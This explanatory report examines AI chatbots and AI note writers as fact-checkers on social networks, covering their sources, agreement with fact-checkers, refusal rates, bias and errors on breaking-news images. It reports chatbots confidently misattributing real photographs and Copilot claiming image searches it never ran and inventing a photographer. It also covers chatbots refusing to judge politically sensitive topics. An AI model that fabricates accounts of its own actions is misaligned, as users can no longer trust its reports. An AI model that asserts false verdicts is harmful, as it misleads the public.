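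Social networks block the bot too. An election official may explain an incident on Facebook or X, where people can read the explanation but the bot often can't. The bot then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. Meanwhile the rumour spreads, and the bot ends up with a second-hand account of the official's public statement.

The bot could read posts on X if DiResta paid for access to X's data or for Grok. She describes this as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". If X ran the feature itself, it would not have to pay for access to its own posts, but it would presumably still have trouble reading statements on Facebook and government sites that block bots.

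For many rumours, there is no evidence to retrieve yet. For example, somebody posts a video of a ballot worker doing something odd, or a photograph of discarded envelopes that supposedly shows destroyed votes. These stories follow familiar patterns, so a model can easily recognise the type, but it can't tell from the pattern what happened in a particular case. DiResta points out that rumours sometimes turn out to be true. Someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate and explain them, and on election day the officials who could do so are busy running the election.

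In Li and Bakker's system, the right outcome for such a rumour is "not enough evidence", but a model might call it false just because earlier rumours of the same kind were false.

Public bodies can make the evidence easier to find. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which works with election officials, ran a website called Rumor Control that quickly answered viral allegations. DiResta says the site was useful because the agency was in contact with local officials and had enough staff to publish credible explanations.

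### Dependence on journalism

When official information is missing or out of reach, AI note writers depend on people who have already done the reporting. Their citations reflect this. Li and Bakker compared the sources in their system's notes with those in human notes on the same set of posts:

| Source | Share of AI notes citing it | Share of human notes citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
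| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Grok's pages on X | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Human contributors relied much more on X itself, where they could cite an original post or a reply. Some cited Grok, which could become circular because Grok has also cited user-written corrections, as it did with the fake airport video in 2025. If a note repeated a mistake from Grok and Grok then cited that note, the mistake would seem to have two sources.

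The pattern extends beyond Li and Bakker's system. R Street found that AI note writers often cited Reuters, the BBC, AP and the fact-checkers Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Every AI note had at least one link, and the average was 2.2. Among human notes, 87.8% had a link, and the average was 1.4.

Grok's public replies are much less transparent about their sources. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and Wack and Warren counted a reply even if it only named an outlet or institution. Grok may depend on journalism just as heavily, but its readers usually can't tell which reporting it used.

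This dependence could become a problem if publishers block bots, as many government sites already do. No single outlet appears in more than 8% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, so losing one would probably do little damage. But if many publishers blocked bots at once, the feature would have to rely on summaries, reposts and whatever sites remained open. A platform might be able to pay for access, but someone like DiResta might not.

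The closure of fact-checkers and local newsrooms would be worse, because their research would never be done. Mahadevan's bot would be directly affected, since it looks for existing fact-checks first. For other systems, citations probably understate the loss. A note may cite a Wikipedia article without mentioning the news reports behind it, and a fact-checker may have been the only person to call the official who knew what happened.

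Some claims would still be checkable without a reporter. A bot with access to the kimchi study can find out that the experiment used mice, and it can check many economic claims against government statistics, which are the main source for them. R Street counted more than 3,500 direct citations of US statistical agencies in notes that disputed factual claims, and AI writers cited the agencies at a higher rate than humans did. It recommends that Congress protect the agencies' funding because both human and AI note writers need their figures.

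A new local rumour may be impossible to check without a reporter. Without such reporting, a system with Li and Bakker's rule would more often give no answer. A chatbot that nearly always gives a verdict would probably keep answering from weaker sources, and if it seldom named them, users would be unlikely to notice that the sources had become weaker.

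## How often the verdicts are right

To measure how often an explanation feature is right, researchers need posts whose correct verdicts they already know. They don't have these verdicts for most of the posts people ask about, so they usually ask professional fact-checkers and count how often the feature agrees with them. But fact-checkers often disagree with each other.

### Fact-checkers as an answer key

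Fact-checking organisations rarely contradict each other on the claims they choose to check. *FACTors* (2025) describes an earlier study of 749 claims that more than one organisation had checked. The verdicts differed in 228 cases, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for differences between rating scales. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) also cites research that found very high agreement among professional organisations.

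The posts that people ask chatbots about are probably harder to rate, because nobody has picked them for being checkable. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared chatbots' verdicts on such posts with those of human fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that in the latest version of the study, three hired professionals agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time.

Chatbots answer in prose, so researchers also have to work out what verdict a reply gives. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 Grok replies into true, false, mixed and declined. The two agreed on 84% of the replies. When both chose either true or false, they agreed on 99%, so nearly all their disagreements were about whether a reply counted as mixed. Some of the measured disagreement between Grok and fact-checkers may therefore come from how researchers interpreted Grok's replies.

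### Grok and Perplexity on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer publicly on X. The February 2026 version of their paper covers 1,671,841 English-language requests from February to September 2025. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of interactions with the two bots. That is less than half the 17.8% that Bobek and colleagues found for Grok, but the two studies sampled and classified requests differently. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X.

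Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

When both bots had rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. The remaining third fell in between, for example when one bot gave a clear verdict and the other a mixed one. If we leave out that third, the bots agreed in at most 79% of cases. Similarly, in Wack and Warren's cross-check, Perplexity matched about four in five of Grok's clear verdicts.

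The comparison with fact-checkers changed between versions of the paper. The September 2026 version has a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*, and two more authors, Hause Lin and Gordon Pennycook. Wack and Warren cite this version's figures for the comparison.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
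| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February, Grok was 9.5 points behind the fact-checkers, a statistically significant gap, and Perplexity was slightly closer at 57.7%. By September, Grok's gap was 1.4 points, which is too small to mean much on 188 posts. More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other, and the rest from Grok agreeing with them more. Wack and Warren attribute the newer figure to "Grok-3", a model version, but don't say whether the verdicts came from the public bot, so the February and September figures may not measure quite the same thing.

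Even if Grok agreed with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other, it could still improve a lot. Suppose all three fact-checkers rated every post. Let *a* be the share of posts on which all three agreed, *b* the share on which they split two to one, and *c* the share on which all three differed. Two fact-checkers picked at random would agree on *a* + *b*/3 of the posts. A system that always gave the majority's rating, or any one of the three ratings when there was no majority, would agree with a random fact-checker on *a* + 2*b*/3 + *c*/3. If the first figure is 59.3%, the second must be between 73% and 80%. At 57.9%, Grok did about as well as another fact-checker working alone, and clearly worse than the panel's combined judgement.

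*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in the first version of the study, the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Not all of these were mistakes by the bots, since a displayed note may object to a post's framing or a side detail rather than its central claim.

### Why the API version did better

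The February version also tested Grok through its API, which lets a program send questions directly to a model. The API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their level of agreement was not significantly different from that among the fact-checkers themselves.

The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but there are several plausible reasons. A researcher using the API can ask for a rating in exactly the form the comparison needs, while the public bot writes a short reply that someone has to interpret. The public bot also has its own system prompt, which contains instructions from its operator that users normally don't see. It answers soon after the user asks, when there may be little evidence. If the researchers queried the API later, the model could have found articles that didn't exist when the user asked. The API may also have offered a stronger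 model.

A chatbot is not always more accurate through its API than on its website. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact got false answers from chatbots, including Gemini, when it queried them through their APIs, but in a later check Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims. A platform therefore has to test the feature its users will see.

### The PolitiFact test

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used claims that fact-checkers had already rated. This is the Stanford-led test of 15 models that found such a benefit from good evidence. The researchers gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, then asked for one of PolitiFact's six ratings: "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" or "Pants on fire", which means false and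 ridiculous. A model could also answer "Not enough information".

The main comparison covers 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. The table shows how often four of the models chose exactly PolitiFact's rating. "Curated evidence" means summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

| Model | Alone | With web search | With curated evidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
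| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| o1 | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |

Without help, the models did very badly. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims "False", so a program that gave that answer every time would have beaten GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, did better. But reasoning models as a group were only slightly better than ordinary ones.

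Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but didn't help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its answers, which suggests it rarely found anything useful. GPT-4o with search gave a link in 64% of its answers. In 46%, it linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim it was judging, so much of its improvement may have come from looking up the answer.

This problem is even greater with the curated evidence. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 article summaries and, in the main test, gave the model the six that best matched each claim. These included the summary of the article about that claim 98% of the time, and every summary stated PolitiFact's verdict. The model was therefore usually given the correct answer and only had to identify which summary applied. The smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, still scored only 41%.

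DeVerna and colleagues report that curated evidence raised models' macro F1, a score that weights the six ratings equally, by 233% on average. They conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, and less by their reasoning. The experiment shows that most models can match a claim to an existing fact-check, but it can't show how well a model would judge the same evidence if no fact-checker had reached a verdict yet.

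Matching is still useful, because people often repeat false claims after fact-checkers have checked them. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of Grok during this year's Middle East conflict, cites earlier research that found Grok more accurate when it has access to relevant professional fact-checks, and says its own findings support this. For such claims, a platform could give its feature a database of fact-checks instead of relying on a web search to find the right one.

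### Why agreement differs from accuracy

All these scores count how often a verdict matches someone else's rating, so a verdict can match and still be wrong. Mismatches can also be harmless. The cases below are made up.

| Fact-checker's rating | Feature's verdict | Match? | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on fire | False | No | Almost none, since both reject the claim |
| Mostly true | Half true | No | A different impression of how serious the flaws are |
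| True | False | No | The reader rejects a true claim |
| False | Not enough information | No | The reader gets no verdict but isn't misled |
| False, from a mistaken report | False, from the same report | Yes | Both mislead the reader |

The PolitiFact scores make the models look less accurate than they are, because near misses count as errors. GPT-4o with search and curated evidence made about 500 errors, and about 300 of them were on "Pants on fire" claims. It also used "False" too often, so it probably gave most of those claims that slightly milder rating. An earlier study by Hoes and colleagues, which DeVerna and colleagues describe, shows how much the scale matters. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false. On the six-point scale, it got 10% of the "True" claims right and 47% of the "Mostly true" ones.

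Chatbots can also agree because they make the same mistake. In June 2025, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about the story six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both told users it was true. A study that compared only those two bots would have counted their answers as agreement.

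A model can also reach the right verdict through different reasoning from a human fact-checker's. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared language models' reasoning about false scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. In the 158 GPT-5 cases it assessed, the model's reasoning matched the humans' in 19.0%, and in another 62.7% it differed but was relevant and had enough support. For a feature that explains posts, somebody would have to check the explanation as well as the verdict.

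A platform would get more use from separate figures for how often the feature calls a true post false, calls a false post true, and gives no verdict. Renault and colleagues' figure for flat contradictions between the bots is a step in this direction, though it doesn't show which bot was wrong.

### Tests of newer models

The models in the PolitiFact test date from July 2024 to March 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the performance of models a platform could use now. Tests from 2026 cover newer models but address different questions.

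In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The sample was small, and it included no true claims, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on false narratives from foreign governments. The chatbots mostly challenged these narratives, as did the AI summaries above search results, though less often. These tests used different claims, so they don't show whether models improved over the year.

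ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots' answers to questions about voting in the United States. Gemini 3.5 Flash was accurate 84% of the time, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on information from past elections in 20% of its answers to English prompts. DiResta counts election rules among the claims that are relatively easy to check. If a model often gets them wrong, a platform should be cautious about using it to judge election rumours.

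Full Fact has begun to measure whether chatbots' answers change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A few were inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. On a social network, two people who asked about the same post on different days could therefore get different verdicts.

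Most of this evidence fits Mantzarlis's assessment that Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale". Being right more often than wrong is a reasonable standard for a researcher tracking thousands of posts, but someone who asks about one post needs to know whether that answer is reliable.

### Letting the feature decline to answer

The feature can make its individual verdicts more reliable by declining to judge some claims. It then needs two scores: coverage, the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, and selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right.

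*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) tested a system designed to withhold a verdict when its evidence is poor. The system answered 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage), and 87 of those 89 verdicts were right (97.8% selective accuracy). If the six unanswered claims counted as errors, its accuracy would be 91.6%. The best rival system scored higher on ordinary accuracy, so a platform choosing between them would have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

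Chatbots have mostly moved the other way. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises two NewsGuard audits a year apart:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Remainder | 51% | 65% |

Refusals fell by 31 percentage points and false answers rose by 17. If the remaining responses were correct, correct answers rose by 14 points, so the chatbots became both more helpful and more misleading. The claims and the models had also changed, so the drop in refusals may not explain the whole change, but NewsGuard attributes the earlier, lower error rate to the chatbots' caution.

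Kalai and colleagues' argument about penalising wrong guesses can also help decide when the feature should answer. If a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and declining scores zero, answering scores better on average only when *p*, the probability of being right, is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the feature should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. An automatic explanation would need a higher threshold than a private answer because a mistake reaches more people.

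The difficulty is estimating *p*. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews research showing that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, and that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of declining when they have too little evidence. DeVerna and colleagues similarly found that when the six summaries did not include the right article, the models often chose a rating anyway, although their instructions were to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant.

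A feature can also decline to give a verdict too often. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system in which one model judged the evidence and a later step validated the verdict. The judge sometimes required a passage that explicitly contradicted the claim, where a person would have drawn the obvious conclusion. For example, human annotators concluded that a film wasn't horror because it was described as science fiction. The validation step reduced accuracy further, from 71% to 65% on AVeriTeC, a public set of test claims.

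The researchers found the second problem only when they recorded the verdicts before and after validation. Until then, the judge had seemed too cautious. They still see a reason to link verdicts to passages, because readers can do little with a verdict without evidence, even if it is usually right. But the six-point loss is large, and a developer could probably recover some of it by telling the model which inferences are allowed.

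Chatbots sometimes refuse to judge a claim because of its subject, whatever the evidence. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Users would need to know whether a feature had found too little evidence or had avoided the topic.

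### Whether the verdicts are politically biased

Critics often accuse AI fact-checkers of favouring the left. Renault and colleagues found that both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. This doesn't prove bias, because those accounts may have posted more false claims.

The rates at which a checker flags each party's posts can't show on their own whether it is biased. Suppose that 30% of the questioned posts from one party's supporters are false, compared with 20% from the other's, and that the checker catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones on both sides. It will flag 30.5% of the first group's posts and 22% of the second's. To find bias, researchers would have to compare the errors, for instance by checking whether true posts from one side are more likely to get a verdict of "false". This requires an answer key that both sides trust.

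Conservatives who distrust fact-checkers will not accept their ratings as the standard for judging the AI's verdicts, and there is some evidence for their suspicion. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) analysed six organisations in the United States and India from 2018 to 2023. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative scores mean critical coverage, PolitiFact and Check Your Fact both scored −0.48 on Donald Trump, and Snopes scored −0.61. But critical coverage is imperfect evidence of bias, because a politician who makes more false claims will get more critical fact-checks.

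The strongest reply to the charge comes from Community Notes, where professional fact-checkers don't decide the outcome. Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* describes an April 2025 paper, also by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which found that notes flag Republicans more often than Democrats. The bridging algorithm should prevent a one-sided group of raters from producing this result alone. But the sources of evidence are not fully independent, since note writers and chatbots both cite professional fact-checks.

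Another approach is to test chatbots on questions with known answers. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, describes a 100-question test designed to elicit left-wing and right-wing falsehoods. Every chatbot except Grok gave more left-wing falsehoods than right-wing ones. Every chatbot correctly answered a question about the share of US households with children that have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The correct answer was less than 1%.

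This is better evidence of bias than a count of flagged posts, because the test has an answer key. But the result depends on which falsehoods the designers chose and whether the questions for each side were equally hard. The correct answer to the hunger question depends on the words "on an average day", and a reader who missed them could easily choose a higher figure without any political motive. A chatbot could also do badly on a quiz and still judge posts fairly when given evidence.

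The sources that chatbots cite do lean left. DeVerna and colleagues found this for OpenAI's search models, even after excluding PolitiFact, the most cited site. They measured each site's leaning by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, so the score reflects a site's audience more than its content. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible. Selecting sources for reliability might therefore produce a left-leaning set even if the model has no left-wing bias, though its developers could also have built in such a bias without noticing.

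None of these studies compares how often a chatbot wrongly rejects true posts from each party, which is the figure that matters most to an author who thinks a verdict is unfair. A platform could measure this by having fact-checkers with different political views rate a random sample of posts without seeing who wrote them, then using only the posts they agree on. This would leave out many of the most contested claims, but both sides would have less reason to reject the result. Trust is already a problem for Grok. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment, people's responses to its fact-checks split along party lines when they knew which chatbot had written them.

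## Breaking news, photographs and video

People use an explanation feature most during breaking news, when the least evidence is available. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, X users mentioned Grok 1.8 million times, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, a report by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, gives these figures and says many users were asking Grok about the war.

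Reporters may need hours or days to trace a video. Until they do, a search mostly finds news stories that confirm the event without mentioning the video, and posts by people who know no more than the user who asked, either of which can mislead a model.

In May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, a video of a plane crash site in Philadelphia circulated as footage of an Indian attack on Karachi's port. Alt News reports that Grok told a user the video "likely" showed Indian missile strikes in Pakistan, because it matched news reports of fires and damage there. The reply mentioned a "DUNKIN" sign in the video but dismissed it as possibly from an unrelated frame, although the sign was a better clue to the location than general news about the war.

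False posts on X can also mislead a model. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, some users claimed that the strike had never happened and the footage was propaganda. Grok then wrongly said that real footage from the school showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. RTÉ, citing the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, says that misinformation on the platform seemed to have influenced the answer.

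Grok's own mistakes can add to the false evidence. In July 2025, it misidentified an Associated Press photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as a picture of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. Users repeated the error and demanded that X flag the real photograph as misinformation. Anyone who then searched X for the picture could have found many posts that seemed to confirm Grok's answer.

### Contradictory answers about the same video

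DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, studied Grok's replies during the first days of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. It collected about 450,000 Grok posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help classify them, and labelled nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict. Nearly half of these were about misinformation and verification.

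The researchers didn't check all 130,000 posts for accuracy. Their evidence about errors comes from a few viral cases. The most detailed is the AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it as footage of Tel Aviv's airport challenged people to ask Grok whether it was real. Grok told him it was "likely fabricated". Users then tagged Grok 353 times and received 312 replies.

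Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies described the video as real footage of damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack from the previous month, and others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but some replies still called the footage real.

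A platform could use this inconsistency by generating several answers before replying and treating a split among them as a sign that the answer is unreliable. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, about 84% of sets of five would include both answers that confirmed it and answers that didn't. This wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Grok also gave different users contradictory answers about whether an account called Daily Iran Military was the Iranian military's official account. But it handled one rumour well. A post with over four million views claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about this and found that it consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. Grok may have been more cautious here because there was no dramatic footage for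 it to match with real news.

Other chatbots also had trouble with pictures of the war. For NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), reporters showed several chatbots photos and videos that supposedly came from the conflict. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was from somewhere else, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Anthropic's Claude said it couldn't authenticate the material.

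### The National Guard photographs

A feature can also do harm by rejecting a genuine picture. In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. On 9 June, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published two photographs of troops sleeping on a crowded floor. It didn't name the photographer and said only that the pictures seemed to show basements or loading docks in federal buildings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted them on X the same day and accused Trump of mistreating the troops.

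One of the first people to reply to the photographs of sleeping troops that Gavin Newsom shared asked why they were so grainy and attached a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT. The answer said the photographs showed troops at Kabul airport during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to the PolitiFact article *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025). The answer also gave a title, "Afghanistan Evacuation", and a date for the photograph, and said that DVIDS, the US military's online image library, had published the set on 22 August 2021.

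All of this was wrong, but the details made it sound as if ChatGPT had found the original. Other users soon accused Newsom of passing off pictures from President Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan as new. Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan, so the two chatbots seemed to confirm each other. It isn't clear whether Grok relied on posts repeating ChatGPT's mistake or made the same mistake independently.

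The commentator Laura Loomer instead accused Newsom of using an AI-generated picture. Dirks, writing for NewsGuard, reports that Loomer's post received 341,000 views in two days, while a post with ChatGPT's answer received 214,300. The two accusations contradicted each other, since the photographs couldn't be both real pictures from 2021 and AI-generated.

Fact-checkers disproved the Afghanistan story by looking for the supposed original. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of DVIDS for every photograph labeled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and published on the date ChatGPT had given. The search returned 78 images, including neither of Newsom's. Reverse image searches found no copy of either photograph from before 9 June. NewsGuard also ran the pictures through Hive, an AI detector, which gave a 0.1% chance that either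 was AI-generated.

PolitiFact published its findings on 10 June. The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* reports that Grok later corrected itself, calling the images real and crediting the *Chronicle*. The user who posted ChatGPT's answer also accepted that the pictures weren't from Afghanistan. The Pentagon confirmed that they were authentic, but Loomer's post stayed up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake videos, photos turn Los Angeles protests into hotbed of misinformation*.

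Unlike in many breaking-news cases, a reliable report already existed when people began to argue. A good first answer would have been that the *Chronicle* had published the photographs that day, said they showed troops in Los Angeles, and hadn't identified the building. Grok did use existing reports to identify another picture shared during the same protests, a photograph of bricks that some users claimed were supplies left for rioters. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, Grok correctly said the photograph came from a Malaysian building supply company. Others had already traced it, and Grok cited Community Notes, *The Guardian* and PolitiFact.

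### How much a published fact-check helps

Grok can take on this kind of work quickly. ASL19, which publishes the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, analysed a year of Grok's replies that mentioned the site, up to August 2026. It found three mentions on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned the site 560 times in 17 languages. If the earlier figures are daily counts, nearly two thirds of those mentions came in the first two days of the war.

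Factnameh began checking footage of the Minab school within hours of the strike. It traced important clips to the school while other users claimed they came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok repeatedly cited these findings. It also used Factnameh's work to answer questions about AI-generated pictures, which both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government were spreading.

This shows that Grok can find and use a specialist's work during a war, but not how often it does. ASL19 counted only replies that named Factnameh, so its data would miss a reply that ignored the site's findings and placed the school in Kabul. The 147 mentions on the first day were also very few compared with the 1.8 million posts mentioning Grok, though many of those posts had nothing to do with Iran, and Grok often doesn't name its sources.

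Some fact-checkers may be making their work harder to find. A survey that ASL19 cites found that 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services. Another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

Full Fact tested the effect of publication more directly. From February 2026, its staff asked chatbots about false claims shortly before publishing articles on them and again afterwards. In five months, they identified 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Another Gemini model said that real footage of a market fire was AI-generated.

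After publication, all the models that had been wrong about the plane window gave the right answer. But two Gemini models still called a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers it collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open the file has to judge it from the words around it, but a feature built into a social network could give the model the file.

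Even then, the model may not give the right evidence enough weight. In March 2026, Grok repeatedly misidentified a real video of fires along a Tehran street as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Users sent it footage of the wildfire to compare, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to revise its answer in light of a Community Note. Grok replied, "Real events yes, this video no." It based this partly on finding no verified reports of the exact scene, which is weak evidence against a new video.

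### Searching for earlier copies

A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture by comparing its colours, shapes and patterns with those of other pictures. Chatbots have often instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, which is less precise because the same description can fit many pictures.

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a 2025 test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked seven chatbots for the location, date and source of each of ten real news photographs. One model confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both pictures showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok identified a flooded Valencia as Venice because someone in the photograph wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

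Only 14 of the 280 answers got the location, date and photographer right. The test is stricter than most users need, because someone checking whether a picture shows yesterday's flood doesn't need the photographer's name. The models are also more than a year old. GPT-5, the newest in the test, sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, and got just over a quarter of its answers completely right.

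Finding an earlier copy of a picture can prove that it doesn't show today's event. Finding no earlier copy proves much less, because the picture could be either a new photograph or a new fake. GPT-5 wrongly called a real Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, partly because it hadn't found the picture in the news. Every model in the test made the same error with at least one real photograph.

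The platform should run the image search itself and give the model the results, because the model might otherwise report a search it never ran. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot reported using three image search engines and extracting data from a file that contained none. It then credited a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake to "John Smith" in Moscow. Mahadevan's rule that the bot may cite only pages a real search returned would work for pictures too. A large network could also search its own archive for earlier uploads of a posted video.

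Language models can still help when no copy exists. They can read blurred signs and recognise landscapes or building styles. CJR cites an investigation in which several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where pictures were taken. A person or another program can then check the suggested location against maps and other footage.

In September 2026, Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping as real. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it as fake, while Copilot answered that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The news site Gizmodo compared the picture with the original from the photo agency Getty. Copilot's answer was safer than Grok's, but a feature that had found the original could have shown users what had changed.

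### Provenance records and AI labels

Provenance data is a signed record of how a file was made. A camera or editing program can record what it did and add a digital signature, a code computed from the file and a secret key. If somebody changes the file or the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches. TikTok, Adobe and OpenAI all use the C2PA standard for these records.

A signed record could have shown when the National Guard photographs were taken, though it might also have helped the authorities identify the photographer. Many files have no record, and a screenshot usually loses it, so a missing record is little help in judging whether a picture is real. Coverage is still incomplete. Chen (2026), in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, reports that a new TikTok transparency tool recognises only AI content made in TikTok's own apps and those of its parent company,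 ByteDance.

Platforms also have to decide which edits to mention. In 2024, Meta put a "Made with AI" label on any picture with certain AI tags, even if the photographer had made only a small edit. Photographers objected, and Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) notes that lightly edited photographs still got the same label as fully generated pictures.

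The labels that X began testing in November 2026 could reduce this confusion because they describe both whether and how somebody used AI in a post. Hutchinson reports that they also explain why X's automated system flagged the post. An author who disagrees can dispute the label, and X can use the response to improve its detector. But a false label could make a real photograph look suspicious before anyone has reviewed the complaint.

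Meta left up an AI-generated video of damaged buildings in Haifa, posted during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran with the words "Live now". In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, demanded better detection and labels, and provenance information on a large scale.

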